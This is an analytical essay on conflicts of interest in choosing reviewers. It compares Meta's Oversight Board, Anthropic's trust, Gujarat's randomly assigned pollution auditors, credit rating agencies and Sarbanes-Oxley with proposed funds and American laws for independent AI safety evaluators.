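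Meta, called Facebook until 2021, consulted the public on the board's design. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company accepted feedback that it should not name the entire board alone. Its *Capturing Feedback* (2019) records a preference for members who would represent all of Facebook's users instead of their own organisations. Users can suggest candidates but cannot vote on them.

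### How members get their seats

The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) sets out the procedure, which gave the company less of a part at each step:

1. Facebook chose four co-chairs, among them Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, and Michael McConnell.
2. The co-chairs and Facebook together chose 16 more members, whom the company presented in Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020).
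3. The trustees, who look after the trust that holds the Board's money, formally appointed all 20.
4. The Board now selects new members itself, and the trustees appoint them.

Under the Oversight Board's current bylaws (2025), a committee of members collects names from a public website, interviews candidates and draws up a list. The whole Board votes on each person, and anyone who wins a majority goes to the trustees, who have 30 days to appoint or reject them. The trustees can veto a candidate but can't substitute their own, so the Board holds the power to nominate.

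Facebook originally meant to help choose members until the Board had 40 of them. In 2023 the Oversight Board told Meta that 26 was the best number, and announced that Meta was withdrawing from the selection process because the first members' terms had ended. Under the original condition, Meta could have kept helping to choose members indefinitely, because a Board of 26 would never reach 40. It is easier to hold a founder to a promise to step back by a certain date than to a promise to step back once the body is complete.

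Members are hard to remove once appointed. They serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total, and the trustees automatically renew anyone who has done the work their contract requires. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, and Meta cannot remove members.

Meta has some say over who is eligible. The code treats taking part in a lawsuit against Meta as a possible conflict of interest, and the trustees can't change the rules on conflicts without Meta's consent, which it may not unreasonably withhold. Members may have to sign confidentiality agreements with Meta, and they can lose their seats for breaking one.

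### Meta's hold on the trustees

Meta appoints the trustees who confirm the Board's members. The trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025) provides for three to six individual trustees. Meta fills vacancies and names the chair, whose vote decides a tie. The trust pays each of them a basic $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation.

A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, during the last six months of any term and the first twelve months of a renewed one. Meta can therefore dismiss a trustee at will for 18 months of a 36-month renewed term. The twelve-month period appears to have been six months until an amendment in December 2025. The other trustees can also remove a colleague at any time by majority vote.

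The trustees take no part in cases, and under the agreement, protecting the members' independent judgment is a vital part of their job. But they approve the budget and can refuse a candidate. If the Board proposed a lawyer who had spent ten years criticising Meta in print, a trustee whose renewed term began in the spring might find reasons to prefer someone else.

### How a founder's choices persist

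A body that fills its own vacancies can become more independent of its founder over time, because members with secure terms need nothing more from the founder and the founder's own picks eventually leave. The Oversight Board's nine-year limit means that all the members who joined in 2020 must leave by about 2029.

However, those members help choose their replacements. Seventeen of them began second terms in April 2023, just as Meta was withdrawing. On a full Board of 26, 14 votes approve a candidate, so the 17 could have decided every admission on their own. If they preferred people who saw the job as they did, and their successors did the same, Meta's preferences in 2020 could still shape the Board in 2040.

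This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. According to Lawfare, the first 20 members included legal professionals, journalists and human rights advocates. Such people are likely to be good at spotting talent in their own fields, but might not notice for years that they need an engineer who understands how Facebook decides which posts to show.

The Board's leadership shows how long early choices can last. Paolo Carozza, Khaled Mansour and Pamela San Martín now lead it, and in Adgully's *Meta appoints new members in its Oversight Board*, a Meta vice-president says the company and the Board selected all three together. In *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, Carozza and San Martín write that Thorning-Schmidt and McConnell have reached the limit for co-chairs but are staying on as members for third terms.

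None of this shows that the Board's members favour Meta, and those it helped to choose were evidently willing to embarrass it. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticised the company for ending its US fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

### Rulings, recommendations and scope

By May 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 binding rulings on individual pieces of content, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). It overturned Facebook in four of its first five decisions, in January 2021, and has overturned Meta in most of its cases since.

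The Board's frequent disagreement with Meta is decent evidence of independence, because a captured board would probably agree with the company more often. But it doesn't mean Meta gets most of its decisions wrong. The Board picks its own cases and looks for those that could guide future policy, so it sees few easy ones. It also issues "summary decisions" in cases where Meta has already admitted a mistake and reversed itself, and counting these as defeats for Meta overstates the Board's willingness to overrule the company.

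Meta must carry out the Board's rulings within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It can check a decision for private information before the Board publishes it, but it can't change the substance. The Board is in a much stronger position than SecureBio is at Anthropic, where publication requires the company's approval.

The Board's policy recommendations are not binding, though Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days. Meta had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (Shopifreaks, 2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of a Reuters report, puts the share of recommendations that Meta implemented at about 75%.

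A percentage like this counts small and large changes equally. One recommendation led Meta to tell users more clearly when it had removed a post because a government had reported it as illegal. Turner reports that the rate of such notifications rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The notifications are useful to the users who receive them, but they matter much less than whether Meta checks facts at all. The Board could only criticise Meta's decision about fact-checking after Meta had made it.

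The Board also cannot hear cases about WhatsApp, private messages or Facebook's marketplace. Meta can refuse to give the Board information that the company considers unnecessary for a decision or thinks it should withhold for legal, privacy or safety reasons.

Suppose Facebook's ranking system spreads posts that make people angry. The Board could order Meta to remove one of those posts if it broke the rules, and could recommend changing the rules, but it could not order Meta to change the ranking system. It might overturn Meta in every case it heard and still never rule on the decision that did the most harm. Overturning Meta shows that members are willing to use their powers, but is little evidence that those powers are adequate.

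The Board's scope has grown slowly. In the second half of 2025, five years after the Board started, it took on its first review of how Meta disables whole accounts. It also agreed to give non-binding advice on expanding Community Notes (context that users add to posts) outside the United States.

### Funding and the search for other clients

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot punish members for a ruling by taking back money it has already given. But Meta decides how much to give next, using the trust's reports on how well the Board is working, and it can give less if it is unhappy with the Board.

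According to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, Meta committed $130 million at the Board's launch and $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut funding significantly that year, had signalled further cuts, and had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions.

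In May Meta promised extra money to keep the Board going through 2028. Shopifreaks reports the amount as $13 million, less than half of what Meta had pledged for a single year in 2024. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza thanked the company for its leadership in supporting independent scrutiny. His thanks may well have been sincere, but it looks odd for a reviewer to thank the company it reviews for funding.

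The cuts came after the Board's criticism of April 2025, but they weren't necessarily a punishment. Platformer reported that Meta was looking for savings to pay for its AI infrastructure and was moving safety work from people to automated systems. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) places the news at the end of a year in which Meta had been dismantling much of its moderation. A founder can cut a reviewer's funding because it has lost interest, even if the two have no dispute.

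Other clients would make the Board less dependent on Meta. It has sought work with AI companies, and its members argue that years of applying Meta's content rules have prepared them to advise developers of generative AI. Taking on this work would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Tolomia reports that Meta has not moved forward with the idea. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement, and they and the Board need it to amend the charter. Meta can therefore still keep the Board from finding another source of income, even though it no longer picks the members.

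### The Real Facebook Oversight Board

In September 2020, before the official Board had taken a case, a group of academics, journalists and civil-rights leaders set up a rival called the Real Facebook Oversight Board. Carole Cadwalladr, a British journalist who had exposed the misuse of Facebook data in political campaigns, helped to organise it. The group objected that Facebook had helped to choose the people who would judge it and was paying them. They also said the official Board could at first hear appeals only about posts Facebook had removed, not harmful ones it had left up, and would not be ready for the US presidential election that November.

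Facebook replied that most of the group were longtime critics using a new outlet for old complaints, and that it had designed its own Board to last. The point about the Board's design was fair, since a body meant to serve for decades need not be ready for one election. But describing the group as longtime critics did not answer their objections, which could be right regardless of who made them.

Some of the critics' objections now have less force, because users can appeal against posts that Meta leaves up and Meta has stopped selecting the board's members. But Meta still selects the trustees and pays for the board. The worry about scope also looks stronger after the decision on fact-checking than it did in 2020.

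The rival board had its own weakness, because its members had appointed themselves and Facebook's users had not chosen them. The members could criticise whatever they liked, but they had no right to see the company's records or overturn its decisions. The official Board could give the company orders, though only on a few matters.

Facebook could have brought the two closer by letting outside groups nominate, say, five of the first 20 members. It would have had to make that right permanent, because under the present rules the Board's majority would choose those five members' successors and could pick people the outside groups would not have nominated.

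### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a different kind of self-renewing body. The trust, which Anthropic described publicly in September 2023, owns a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic designed that number to grow into a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their successors. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, became a trustee in 2025. That year, the trustees also appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board.

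Meta's trustees depend on Meta for renewal, whereas Anthropic's depend on one another. This gives Anthropic's trust a better chance of becoming independent of the company that set it up, although its first trustees' preferences can persist, as can those of the Oversight Board's first members. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement, which limits its independence.

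The trust helps govern Anthropic but does not audit it. The directors it elects can question the chief executive or vote to replace him, but they share responsibility for the company's decisions and so cannot review them as outsiders. Outside evaluators such as METR, which Anthropic chooses, have the job of checking whether its safety claims are true. Anthropic could give the trustees the right to nominate those evaluators. The managers whose work is under review would then no longer make the choice, but it would be made by people whose predecessors Anthropic picked.

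## Auditors chosen by lot in Gujarat, and raters paid by issuers

Anyone who chooses a reviewer, or chooses the people who will choose one, can pass on their own preferences. Choosing by lot avoids this. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tried it with the private auditors who check factories for pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year experiment. Its results are probably the best evidence available on what happens when a company can no longer pick its reviewer.

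Under the old rule, each plant hired and paid an auditor to measure its emissions and report them to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The regulator wanted to know which plants broke the limits, but an auditor who reported a violation risked not being hired again.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. The researchers moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old rule. The new system made four changes:

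- A lottery decided which auditor went to which plant.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fee fixed in advance, so a plant could neither bargain over the fee nor withhold it.
- A separate team went back to some plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The reform assigned auditors by lot. The experiment also used a lottery to decide which plants the reform would cover, which made the test fair because the 233 plants chosen had no special reason to be cleaner or better run than the other 240.

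The researchers also used the repeat measurements to identify auditors who were lying. Auditors and recheckers used the same technology and standard procedures to measure six water pollutants and three air pollutants. If an auditor reported a chimney as clean and the recheckers found it well over the limit, the auditor's report was suspect.

Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

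The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Auditors' pollution readings rose because they had been too low. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another). This reduction was modest, but the researchers achieved it without changing the legal limits. It matters more than the better reporting because people in Surat breathe the air.

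The experiment can't show how much of this came from the lottery, because the new system also took away plants' control over the auditor's fee and added the chance that someone would repeat the auditor's readings. The threat of a repeat visit might have made auditors honest even if the plants had still hired them. Separating the effects would have taken more groups of plants, for example one with rechecks but no lottery.

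The regulator adopted much of the package anyway. According to 3ie, the regulator's leaders formally approved changes in 2012, and a revised scheme dated January 2015 provided for random allocation, predetermined fees and rechecks by academic experts. 3ie does not mention extra pay for accuracy in its description of the scheme.

### A model of repeat business

A simple model helps to show what each change might do. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

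An auditor discovers that a plant is over the limit and must decide whether to say so. The auditor reports the violation if the expected penalty for a false report is greater than the business it expects to lose by being honest:

*q × F > d × V*

Here *q* is the chance that someone catches a false report, and *F* is what the auditor loses if that happens. *V* is the profit the auditor expects from the plant's future contracts, and *d* is how much more likely the plant is to drop an auditor that reports a violation.

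Suppose future contracts with the plant are worth 30,000 rupees in profit to the auditor. The plant drops 10% of auditors who report that it is clean and 80% of those who report that it isn't, so *d* is 70% and an honest report that the plant isn't clean costs the auditor 21,000 rupees on average. A false report costs the auditor 100,000 rupees if someone catches it, but the chance of that is 5%. The expected penalty is therefore 5,000 rupees, so the auditor lies because honesty would cost more.

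| Arrangement | Expected cost of honesty | Expected penalty for lying | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor, few rechecks | 21,000 | 5,000 | Compliance |
| Plant hires the auditor, more rechecks (*q* = 20%) | 21,000 | 20,000 | Compliance |
| Lottery, few rechecks | 0 | 5,000 | Violation |
| Lottery, few rechecks, plant offers a bribe of 8,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | Compliance |
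| Lottery, more rechecks, same bribe | 8,000 | 20,000 | Violation |
| Lottery, more rechecks, auditor also sells the plant consulting | 25,000 | 20,000 | Compliance |

With a lottery, the plant cannot withhold the auditor's next contract, so *d* falls to zero and even a small risk of punishment keeps the auditor honest. Without a lottery, the regulator would have to catch more than 21% of false reports to do the same. Even with a lottery, the plant could offer the auditor something else, such as a bribe, and rechecks are then needed to make lying not worth the risk. Rechecks also discourage auditors from inventing a plausible number without visiting the plant, which a fixed fee would otherwise reward.

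The last row assumes a 50% chance that the plant cancels consulting work worth 50,000 rupees to the auditor. Choosing auditors by lot cannot remove that threat. Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates the same problem.

Plants may also tell each other which auditors are strict. An auditor with ten other clients, each 5% more likely to leave as a result, could lose another 15,000 rupees by being honest at a plant that never hired it. A reform that covers only some plants leaves auditors under some of the old pressure to be lenient.

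### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit ratings have a longer history of the same conflict. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. John Moody founded the first rating agency in 1909 to help investors judge railway bonds, and investors paid for ratings until the 1970s. The agencies then began to publish their ratings and charge the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* attributes this change partly to photocopiers, which let subscribers share ratings with people who hadn't paid. Under the new arrangement, issuers could choose the agency they paid.

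Two leading agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's. Once issuers paid both, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality and a strict rating would hurt the issuer more.

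The comparison is clever because anything that made a bond safer should have affected both agencies' ratings. It shows that S&P became more generous, but not that the generous ratings were wrong. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), however, finds that over the same period, agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. If so, S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. The link with higher fees fits either explanation, because an agency that earns more from a bond has more reason to please the issuer and more money to study the bond carefully.

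Having investors pay for ratings again would not guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors bias their ratings towards what those clients want, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors watching. For example, a fund that already owns a bond would prefer it to be rated highly.

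The conflict did the most damage in the 2000s, when banks turned bundles of mortgages and other debts into complicated securities known as structured products. A few large firms sold almost all of them, so losing one client could seriously hurt an agency's profits. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the US Senate, Franken (2013) quoted an S&P official who wrote about adjusting the agency's criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Many of the highly rated mortgage securities later failed and helped cause the financial crisis of 2008.

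Brookings thinks that ordinary corporate bonds avoided these problems because so many companies issue them that no single one matters much to an agency. The study by Jiang and colleagues suggests that S&P did not avoid them entirely, even with these bonds. Still, an agency with a thousand small clients risks much less by upsetting one of them than an agency with five big ones does.

The bad ratings had other causes besides issuers' power. Brookings adds that the agencies skimped on staff and used models with little data from periods of falling house prices. Many investors also wanted high ratings, which let banks hold less capital and let pension funds buy riskier securities than their rules were meant to allow. This complicates the argument that those who bear the risk should choose the reviewer, because these investors stood to lose money if the ratings were wrong.

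### The Franken amendment

In 2010, Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed to stop issuers from choosing who rated their structured products. A new independent board would assign an agency to give each product its initial rating. Most of the board's members would be investors, such as managers of pension funds and university endowments, because they had the most at stake. Rating agencies, banks and academics would also have seats.

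Franken's board would consider an agency's capacity and expertise and, over time, its track record when assigning work, although Brookings describes the assignment as random. A lottery gives nobody discretion to abuse, but it sends as much work to a careless agency as to a careful one, provided both are qualified. Franken's method would reward careful agencies, but the board would need a fair way to measure their accuracy, which is difficult when a mortgage security may take years to fail. The agencies might also all adopt whichever rating method scored best with the board, and then make the same mistake.

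The Senate passed the amendment with 11 Republican votes, but the final Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required the SEC to study the idea first. The law, in the US Code (2020), then directs the SEC to create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate in the public interest". This wording gave the SEC wide discretion not to create one.

SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and according to its title page the Commission itself had expressed no view. The report sets out the advantages and disadvantages of three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme that encouraged unpaid second ratings, and other ways of paying the agencies. The staff recommended a meeting to discuss these options, which the SEC held on 14 May 2013. The SEC had taken no further action when Brookings reviewed the matter about three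 years later.

The SEC therefore let the amendment lapse without formally rejecting it. Franken's account of the meeting helps explain why. A representative of S&P warned that government assignment could slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital, while Jules Kroll, who ran a smaller agency, supported a rotating system. Both had an obvious interest, since S&P, Moody's and Fitch issued about 91% of ratings of structured products at the end of 2011, and assignment would probably have sent more of that work to firms like Kroll's. Neither side had evidence from a trial, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

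The programme of unpaid second ratings had produced only one or two by the time the staff reported. Troy Paredes, an SEC commissioner, pointed out that publishing unsolicited negative ratings may not be a good way to win business from issuers. An agency that hopes to be hired later therefore has a reason not to publish negative ratings, even of bonds it isn't paid to rate.

### Audit committees after Enron

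Congress had chosen a milder remedy for a similar conflict after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

For companies listed on American stock exchanges, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee of the company's own board of directors. The committee also sets the auditor's fee and oversees its work, and committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The Act also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate every five years, and created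 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors.

Each part of the Act improves a different term in the model. Directors who did not prepare the accounts have less reason than managers to punish an auditor for criticising them, which lowers *d*. The ban on consulting reduces *V*, and inspections increase *q*. The company still pays the auditor and decides whether to keep it, so *d* does not fall to zero.

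Enron had an audit committee chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school, so a respectable committee is not enough. Directors depend on managers for much of what they know about the company. A more basic limitation for AI is that directors are supposed to serve investors. An audit of the accounts mainly protects those investors, but a safety review of an AI model protects many people who own no shares and whom the directors have no general duty to put first. A committee could honestly decide that delaying a model for three months would cost shareholders more than they would gain from reducing the danger to outsiders.

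The White House Accord on Super Intelligence borrows the committee from this arrangement but leaves out two parts that may well be more useful: a public inspector of the auditors and a ban on auditors selling other services to the developer.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reforms depended on conditions that AI reviewers do not have. The state had a legal limit for each pollutant, two teams could measure the same chimney in the same way, and there were enough auditors to make a lottery worthwhile.

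Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has no such limits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability, use different tests and scoring rules, and often don't state what would make a model pass or fail. Results can vary with small differences in how evaluators set up a test or which version of the model they test. A developer can also change the model during the evaluation.

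This makes rechecks a much weaker deterrent. If one team finds no sign that a model deceives its users and another team does, the first may have been lenient, but it may also have had less time or worse luck. It could fairly argue that failing to find a fault doesn't prove that none exists. The chance of catching a false report, *q* in the model, may stay low however many rechecks there are when the tests are contested. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same problem, because there is no agreed true reading to compare theirs with.

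Some claims about AI, however, can be rechecked much as a chimney's emissions can. A developer may say that its monitoring system was on throughout a training run, or that a safeguard blocks a fixed set of dangerous requests. Two teams with the same records or the same model should get almost the same answer. Random rechecks of these narrower claims could work well now, while research continues on harder questions, such as whether a model is hiding its aims.

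The shortage of evaluators is a separate problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

The groups also specialise, so a lottery among all of them might send SecureBio's biologists to test a model for deception. A lottery limited to groups with the right skills might have only one or two entrants, so the developer could guess the winner in advance. The winner would also know that it would soon review the same developer again.

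AI developers are also few, so their position is closer to that of the banks that sold structured products than to that of Gujarat's factories. An evaluator with only five potential clients can't easily risk annoying one of them. The small number of developers makes it more important to remove their power to withhold the next contract, but harder to do so with a lottery.

Developers can withhold access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need good relations with a developer to see its future models, which may pressure them to soften their findings. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its staff would still lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped giving them access. Paying evaluators from a fund won't remove this pressure unless the developer must also give access to whomever the fund sends.

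### A common fund for AI reviewers

Koivula and Tlaie's July 2025 proposal would apply two of Gujarat's changes to AI. Someone other than the developer would choose the reviewer, and a common pool would pay for the work. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in equipment and buildings for general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

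The fund would set standards for who qualifies and approve evaluation methods. It would also assign evaluators to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie would let the fund choose the evaluators instead of drawing them by lot. This is sensible when so few groups are qualified, because a person making the choice can notice that the only available expert on biological weapons has just left the company under review.

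Five contributors would give the fund between $50 million and $250 million a year, less than the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in embedded evaluation. But the field is small, and if 300 evaluators cost $300,000 each, the total would be $90 million a year. For now, the fund would probably run short of experienced people before money, so it would make sense to spend some of its income on training more.

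The weakest part of the plan is that companies would contribute voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked an evaluation could not refuse to pay the evaluator, but it could leave the fund or contribute less the following year. The fund's managers would know this when they chose evaluators. Similarly, Meta's Oversight Board can decide individual cases independently, but it still depends on Meta for next year's budget.

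The plan also leaves out repeat evaluations by a second team, apart from a general endorsement of having two people check important work. The Gujarat experiment tested the changes together, so its 80% fall in false reports is not evidence for a fund that adopts only some of them.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter version that deals with several of these problems. A law would require developers to pay into the fund in advance. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Developers and evaluators would have no part in governing the administrator. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement.

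Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee would first judge their expertise, security and methods, then compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. If several groups qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or choose by competition. The evaluator would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, not for reaching a favourable result or finding more faults.

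Kalkar and colleagues also propose rechecks similar to Gujarat's. The body that approves evaluators would review a random sample of their work, along with the most consequential evaluations and any that drew credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block its use.

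They cite the PCAOB as a precedent, and it shows that a law can make companies pay for oversight without giving them control of it. But the PCAOB's fees pay for the inspectors of auditors, while each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The precedent therefore supports compulsory funding better than it supports assignment by an administrator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer example, because it can require an outside review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, with the firm paying.

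Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They list alternatives to having developers pay, including insurers, industry levies and business customers in risky fields, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence on which works best. Insurers have an advantage over a public fund because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer would care only about the harm it had agreed to cover, and might have no reason to look for other harms.

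Waiting for better evidence can also cause long delays. The SEC spent years studying the assignment of rating agencies without trying it even on a small scale. A fund could start with claims that two teams can check in the same way, assign evaluators by lot wherever at least three groups are qualified, and leave other evaluations under the present arrangements for comparison. There are far too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment, but each makes many claims, which a fund could divide at random between the old system and the new.

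Someone must still appoint the people who run the fund. Kalkar and colleagues want an independently selected committee to oversee assignments, but they don't say who would select it. Franken gave most of the seats on his board to investors, who would lose money if the ratings were wrong. An AI fund could similarly give most of its seats to hospitals, schools and trade unions whose members work with the systems. Like many investors before 2008, some of these groups might want a lenient reviewer, especially if they had already bought the system or were counting on the savings.

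## American laws under which the state licenses reviewers and the developer picks one

Kalkar and colleagues propose that an administrator, rather than the developer, assign reviewers. American legislators have mostly let developers choose. In the design they favour, a government licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each developer hires one and pays its fee.

### Regulatory markets

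Much of the thinking behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins University and calls her idea "regulatory markets". *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, describes the idea as requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold accountable for safety standards. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued for a version that he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

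The main argument for this approach is that legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies that build it, and a testing rule they write this year may be out of date next year. So the government states the result it wants, for example that a model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, and leaves the verifiers to work out how to test for it. A verifier that invents a better test can use it without waiting for a new law, and its competitors have to catch up. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, praises a federal bill because it would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

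This is a good argument for letting private experts design the tests, but it doesn't explain why the developer should pick the expert. A government could license five verifiers and assign them to developers. The verifiers would be just as close to the technology, and could compete for more assignments by inventing better tests. Ball's comparison with banks supports this alternative, because banks do not choose their examiners.

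Competition also tends to give customers what they want. Hospitals want scanners that find tumours, so manufacturers compete to build scanners that find more of them. A developer that hires a verifier may well want to know about its model's faults, but it also wants a favourable report to show regulators, so verifiers could compete either to find more faults or to write more favourable reports.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about that summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both writers advocate the model, and Freedman runs Fathom. They argue that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are fit to fly, that drug companies don't have the final say on their own trials, and that public companies don't decide whether their accounts deserve a clean audit.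 All three examples support outside review, but they differ in who chooses the reviewer. A drug company cannot take its trial results to a friendlier regulator, whereas a public company chooses its auditor through a committee of its board.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put this model into a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would create two kinds of review.

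Developers of the most powerful models would face an annual compliance audit if, over three years, they had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. A licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would continuously assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, judging whether their frameworks and practices are good enough.

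Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before selling a model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, but the framework has weak rules for models that only the developer's staff use. The developer could pass the compliance audit by keeping its promise, but an IVO could still object to those weak rules.

The bill defines "good enough" as a level of precaution at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could therefore agree on how dangerous a model is but reach opposite conclusions because one expects it to speed up cancer research. A developer free to choose between them would prefer the one who expects greater benefits. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. An AI system that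 harmed hospital patients one at a time by ranking them badly would not meet this definition, however many it harmed.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan of its tests and methods, disclose its funding and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, because AI developers would pay the IVOs' fees. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest, and much of the bill's value would therefore depend on how one appointee interprets "independence".

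The bill gives an IVO considerable power once a developer has hired it. The developer must grant timely access to records, systems and staff. The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months, and it sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't ask for softer wording before the government sees the findings, as it could if it had to approve the reports first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the fixes are adequate.

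If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model. An evaluator such as METR has no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI today. But this power also gives a developer more reason to care which IVO it hires.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, which goes further than the earlier laws of California and New York, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement covers frontier-model developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the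 starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large enough.

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, as the compliance auditor in the federal bill does. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must also be independent and suitably experienced, have access to all the necessary material, and respect the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The state apparently has no body that licenses auditors, so a developer can choose anyone who meets these conditions and will usually be the first to decide whether someone does.

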